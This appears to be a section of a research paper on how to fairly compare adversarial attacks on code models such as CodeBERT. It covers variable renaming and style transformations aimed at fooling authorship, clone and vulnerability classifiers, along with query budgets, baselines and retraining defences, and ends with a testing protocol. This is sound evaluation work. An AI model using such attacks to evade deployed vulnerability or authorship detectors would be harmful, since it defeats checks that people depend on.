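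The average query counts for CodeBERT on authorship attribution are almost certainly 100 times too high, perhaps because the software formatted them as percentages along with the success rates. CodeBERT classified 109 of the 132 test programs correctly. Greedy search's average is 46,172.48 queries, and multiplying that by 109 gives 5,032,800, allowing for rounding. The same calculation gives an exact multiple of 100 for all eight searches, including random search, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if the averages were correct.

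If so, greedy search used about 249 queries per program, the genetic algorithm 1,552 and MHM 1,775. MHM's count for clone detection becomes 2,247, close to the other study's figure. The calculation also works only if the average covers all 109 attacked programs, although the paper's definition mentions only queries that led to successful examples. The ratio of 6.2 doesn't change, but anyone who copied the raw counts into a comparison with another paper would make these attacks appear to need 100 times as many queries as they do.

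### What has to match, and who gains when it doesn't

| Condition | Typical breach | Which way the result moves |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the victim | one attack uses gradients, the other only scores | towards the attack with more access |
| Allowed transformations | one attack may restructure code, the other only renames | towards the attack with more kinds of edit |
| Candidate pool | 90 names against 30, or random names against natural ones | usually towards the larger or less natural pool |
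| Query budget | each attack runs until its own stopping rule | towards the longer search on success, and the shorter one on cost |
| Victim checkpoint | the baseline's figure comes from another team's model | towards the attack with the weaker victim |
| Programs | one attack skips programs it can't change | towards the attack that skips them |
| Success criterion | one attack needs a score of 0, the other any drop | towards the looser rule |
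| Validity check | only one attack has to pass tests | towards the unchecked attack |
| Tuning | the new attack gets custom settings, the baseline its defaults | towards the new attack |
| Repeated runs | one run each, or the best of several | towards the luckier attack, or the one with more chances |
| Random-search baseline | none, or one with very few queries | towards every guided search |

Matching attacks on only part of a condition may not make their comparison fair. *An Extensive Study* made its comparison more even by giving several attacks 30 candidates per variable and removing ACCENT's limit on how many identifiers it could rename. But ALERT still had to use names that fit the context, while WIR-Random drew random ones, so we can't conclude from WIR-Random's higher success rate that it searches better.

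The timing of the validity check also affects the comparison. If researchers check programs only after an attack has stopped, an attack that stops at a broken program cannot use its remaining queries to find a working one. A fairer test checks each program that changes the model's prediction and, if the program is broken, rejects it and lets the attack continue.

#### Tuning

Duan and colleagues ran every baseline with its recommended settings, which is better than inventing new ones. But for their own attack, Strike, they also tested several values of each main setting on clone detection with CodeBERT. This could have given Strike an advantage, though probably a small one, because success levelled off near the default values and larger values mainly added queries. A fairer comparison would try the same number of settings for every attack, on programs that don't appear in the final test.

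#### Repeated runs

Luck can affect the results of any search that makes random choices, and of any attack tested on a small set of programs. On authorship attribution with CodeBERT, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 42 of 109 programs and greedy search on 37. The 95% interval for greedy search runs from roughly 25% to 43%, so a lead of five programs is weak evidence that the genetic algorithm is stronger. Wen and colleagues don't report repeated runs or intervals. *HogVul* averages ten runs. Duan and colleagues average three and test the differences for statistical significance, comparing the attacks program by program.

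Comparing results program by program can also show differences between attacks with similar average success rates. With token-based names, greedy search and MHM both succeeded on about 61% to 62% of the vulnerability programs. But in the benchmark's overlap analysis, each found a substantial share of examples that the other missed, so a tester might want to run both.

Repeated searches on one checkpoint don't show how the attack would perform after retraining the victim model. A claim about CodeBERT in general requires tests on several separately trained copies.

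#### The random-search baseline

Random search shows how much of an attack's success comes from trying many changes rather than choosing them well, but only if it has the same pool and budget as that attack. In the benchmark, random search succeeded on 26.2% of programs and, after the correction above, used about eight queries per program. Greedy search with the same kind of names used 61, and the genetic algorithm used nearly 1,300. Random search might have caught up with more attempts, so its lower success rate doesn't show how much guided search helps.

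### How the budget can reverse a ranking

Suppose two attacks use the same edits on the same victim. Attack A is a greedy search that ranks the variables and quickly tries the most promising names. Attack B keeps a population of programs, so it starts slowly but can find combinations that A misses. The success rates in this table are invented:

| Queries allowed per program | Attack A | Attack B |
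|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 6% |
| 100 | 34% | 15% |
| 200 | 42% | 30% |
| 500 | 46% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 47% | 58% |
| 2,000 | 47% | 64% |

Attack A is clearly better with 100 queries and attack B with 1,000. A researcher who reported results at only one of these budgets could honestly call either attack stronger, depending on the budget chosen. The usual practice of letting each attack run until it stops is no better, because A might stop after 300 queries and B after 2,000.

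A researcher can draw this curve of success rate against query budget from a single run with a high query limit by recording the query on which each program was first misclassified. The success rate at 200 queries is the share of programs misclassified by the 200th query. This fails if the attack's search depends on the limit. HogVul, for example, changes the balance between exploring and converging as its run progresses, so the first 200 queries of a long run aren't the same as a complete 200-query run.

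At the other end of the table, A stops improving because it has tried every variable once. A fair test should let it use its remaining queries, perhaps by starting again with the variables in a different order. A second search can help. In the benchmark, the genetic algorithm averaged 49.3% with token-based names, and adding a separate run of greedy search with RNNS's ranking raised the average to 56.2%. If the query counts add up, the second search needed only about 263 more queries per program.

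*HogVul* proposes comparing attacks with different budgets by dividing success rate by the number of queries. This measure strongly favours attacks that stop early. In the benchmark, random search scored about 3.2 percentage points per query, greedy search with random names 0.75, and the genetic algorithm 0.04. Random search therefore ranks far ahead of the others, even though it failed on about three quarters of the programs.

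### Counting work that doesn't reach the victim

An attack can lower its query count by doing more work beforehand or by using other models. If it needs S queries to the victim for preparation and then q queries for each program, its average cost over N programs is

cost per program = q + S ÷ N

Suppose an attack uses 10,000 queries to get labels for training a substitute model, then 20 more on each program it attacks. Over ten programs, it averages 1,020 queries per program, about twice as many as an attack that needs 500 per program and no preparation. Over 1,000 programs, the average falls to 30. The two attacks use about the same number of queries when there are 21 programs. Leaving out the preparation always favours the attack that needs it, so a paper should report the number of preparation queries, S, separately and say how many programs it expects an attacker to target.

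Calls to the attacker's own models, such as Strike's requests to a language model, should be reported in a separate column from queries to the victim model. Leaving them out understates the work the attack requires, but they shouldn't be added to the victim's queries because they don't alert the victim's owner. Running time on the same machine gives a common measure of the total work.

Access to data can also give an attack an advantage. Strike takes its replacement names from the non-test part of each benchmark, which also supplies the victim's training examples. An outside attacker might have to use other code. Duan and colleagues point out that earlier attacks collected names the same way, but a baseline without access to the same collection would still be at a disadvantage.

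### Comparing whole attacks

One reasonable objection to this matching is that forcing every attack to use the same names could remove the idea that made one of them good. Nobody attacks a model with a search algorithm alone. ALERT's natural names are part of the attack, and a company testing its vulnerability detector cares about what the complete tool finds.

The benchmark supports this objection to some extent, because the parts of an attack affect one another. Random names help MHM but ruin CodeAttack's search, which rejects changes that alter the program too much. Greedy search does best with code-based names, while MHM does worst with them. So no single pool of names is neutral, and which search algorithm is best may depend on the pool.

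But a comparison of whole attacks can't explain why one of them won. Wen and colleagues report in their abstract that their best method outperforms ALERT by up to 22.57%. This is a difference in percentage points on authorship attribution, and it combines a change of pool with a change of search:

| Candidate pool | ALERT's search | RNNS's ranking plus a genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Token-based | 52.07% | 61.92% |
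| Code-based | 63.44% | 74.64% |

The 22.57 points are the difference between the top-left and bottom-right cells. Changing the pool first adds 11.37 points and then changing the search adds 11.20, so about half of the lead comes from the pool. The new method also runs two independent searches and needs only one to succeed, whereas ALERT passes the result of its greedy search to its genetic algorithm. Wen and colleagues give no query counts for these combinations, so part of the 11.20 points could come from a larger query budget.

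ALERT may also have underperformed here. Its 52.07% is the same as greedy search alone, while in ALERT's own paper the genetic stage added 5.5 and 14.7 points on this task. Either the genetic stage added nothing on any of the three victim models or it didn't work properly.

Both kinds of comparison are useful as long as the conclusion matches the design:

| Design | Question it answers |
|---|---|
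| Complete attacks, with the same access, budget and validity check | Which tool finds the most failures in this victim? |
| Different searches with the same pool | Which search makes better use of these names? |
| Different pools with the same search | Which names are more damaging? |
| Every search with every pool | Do the parts depend on each other? |
| One attack on several victims | Which victim resists this attack best? |
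| Gradients against scores, with the same edits | How much is access to gradients worth? |

A comparison of complete attacks still needs most of the conditions in the earlier table. A user may reasonably accept a comparison in which one tool has a better list of names, but not one in which that tool had ten times as many queries or nobody checked whether its programs still worked. If naturalness matters, the comparison also needs a minimum standard for it, such as a limit on the share of examples that reviewers notice.

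### Attacks on defended victims

The tests on ALERT's retrained victims showed that a model can resist stored examples, made for its original version, and still fall to a new attack. Wen and colleagues measured both kinds of resistance. They split the test data in half, used one half for retraining and the other for evaluation, and retrained a separate set of victims for each attack. These are the average success rates with token-based names:

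| Attack | Before retraining | Stored examples after retraining | New attack after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 46.3% | 22.8% | 39.0% |
| Genetic algorithm | 50.6% | 22.9% | 42.9% |
| ALERT | 49.0% | 21.6% | 38.9% |
| Greedy with RNNS's ranking | 46.6% | 24.4% | 35.0% |
| MHM | 37.8% | 23.4% | 27.9% |

Judging by the stored examples, retraining cut ALERT's success rate by more than half. When ALERT could search again against the retrained model, its success rate fell by only about ten percentage points. The retrained model handled many of the names in the stored examples, but ALERT found others that worked.

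Stored examples also give a misleading ranking of the attacks. MHM is second of the five in that column and last in the next. An attack run again after retraining can even succeed more often than before, as greedy search did on vulnerability detection, where its success rate rose slightly to 62.4%.

The paper's summary makes the defence look a little better than it was. It gives an average improvement in robustness of 26.94%, which comes from stored examples with code-based names, and a remaining attack success rate of 37.09%, which comes from new attacks with token-based names. New attacks with code-based names had an average success rate of 40.8%.

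Even the last column doesn't show which attack is strongest against a defended model, because each attack was run on victims trained on its own examples. A fair comparison would run all the attacks on the same retrained victim. Retraining it only on ALERT's examples would put ALERT at a disadvantage, so the researcher should either use examples from every attack or repeat the test with each attack's examples in turn.

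Extra ordinary training data can also make adversarial retraining look more effective than it is. Wen and colleagues mixed the successful adversarial programs with the original ones from half of the test set, so the retrained models also saw new ordinary examples. Accuracy on authorship attribution rose by about 22 points, perhaps partly because the models had seen more of each author's code. Retraining another copy on the ordinary programs alone would show how much the adversarial versions contributed.

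Duan and colleagues tested each retrained model on stored examples from several attacks. On vulnerability detection, models retrained with Strike's examples classified 68.6% of Strike's stored examples correctly, compared with 55.4% after training on CODA's and 50.8% after training on ALERT's. So the choice of training examples matters, but Duan and colleagues say that their test covers only fixed sets of examples. It doesn't measure how often Strike would succeed if it attacked the retrained models again.

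### A protocol for DAMP, Imitator and ALERT

The three attacks differ in their access to the model, the edits they make to code, and the models they were first tested on, so a single ranking would mean little. It would be better to test them all on the same model in two rounds. In the published round, each attack makes its own edits. In the matched round, all three can only rename local variables, using names from a shared pool.

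CodeBERT, fine-tuned to identify who wrote a C++ program, is a suitable victim model. Imitator was built for this task and ALERT for this type of model. DAMP was built for neither, so the researcher should first reproduce its published result on code2vec and then separately test the version adapted to CodeBERT.

| | DAMP | Imitator | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | gradients | scores | scores |
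| Published round | renames one variable or adds an unused one | 36 style transformations | renames variables with names that fit the context |
| Matched round | ranks the shared names by gradient | tree search over renamings | greedy search, then a genetic algorithm |
| Random baseline | random names for a random variable | random sequences of transformations | random choices from ALERT's own lists |

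The test could then proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the victim and the programs.** Use the 204 programmers and eight exercises from the Imitator experiments. Train the victim on five exercises, keep one for tuning the attacks and test on the other two, which gives 408 programs. Leave out programs that exceed CodeBERT's length limit, and attack every remaining program that the victim classifies correctly. A program with no variable to rename counts as a failure for a renaming attack.

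2. **Separate the levels of access.** Rank only Imitator and ALERT against each other as black-box attacks, and report DAMP as a white-box reference. Technion (2020) describes a first step on DAMP's project page that uses gradients to find the most influential variable, so the new version should use that rule instead of picking a variable at random. DAMP can join the black-box ranking only if it takes its gradients from a substitute model, and any queries used to train that model must count.

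3. **Build the shared pool.** For the matched round, collect 30 names per variable from code outside the experiment. Choose names that CodeBERT splits into the same number of pieces as the original, because DAMP's gradient can't score longer or shorter ones. All three attacks should use the same renaming tool. Since DAMP changes only one variable, run this round once with that limit for everyone and once without it, letting DAMP move on to another variable when the first one fails.

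4. **Tune equally.** Try 20 settings for each attack on the tuning exercise, including the published defaults, and then fix them. DAMP's settings should include wider and deeper searches than the original two steps.

5. **Set the budgets.** Report success at 10, 100, 500 and 2,000 queries per program. Count DAMP's gradient computations separately from its ordinary queries. List preparation, calls to other models and running time next to each curve.

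6. **Use one definition of success.** Make every attack untargeted, since ALERT has no targeted version. When the predicted author changes, compile the program and compare its output with the original's on the contest inputs. If either check fails, the attack continues and the queries it has used still count.

7. **Repeat and compare.** Run each attack and its random baseline five times with different random seeds. Compare the attacks program by program, and give a 95% interval for each difference. Repeat the main test on two more copies of the victim, trained with different seeds, before making a claim about CodeBERT in general.

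8. **Check how the code looks.** Show reviewers a random sample of successful examples mixed with unaltered programs, without saying which attack made them. Include programs on which all three attacks succeeded, so that no attack gains by succeeding only on easy ones.

9. **Attack a defended copy.** Retrain the victim with equal numbers of examples from all three attacks, using programs outside the test set. Train a control copy on the same original programs without the adversarial versions. Then run every attack again on both copies, with the same budgets.

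If the victim classifies about 360 of the test programs correctly, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Running three attacks and three baselines five times each in two rounds would take at most about 43 million queries on the first victim. The extra victims, the defended copies and the second version of the matched round would add to that. However, *An Extensive Study* made more than 100 million queries, so a test of this size is practical on models like CodeBERT.

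The two rounds can have different winners. If Imitator beats ALERT in the published round but loses in the matched round, its advantage comes from the style transformations, not the tree search. If DAMP finds successful names with far fewer model runs in the matched round, the difference estimates how much gradients help against this victim. If an attack does no better than its own random baseline at 2,000 queries, its search adds nothing at that budget, even if its success rate is high.
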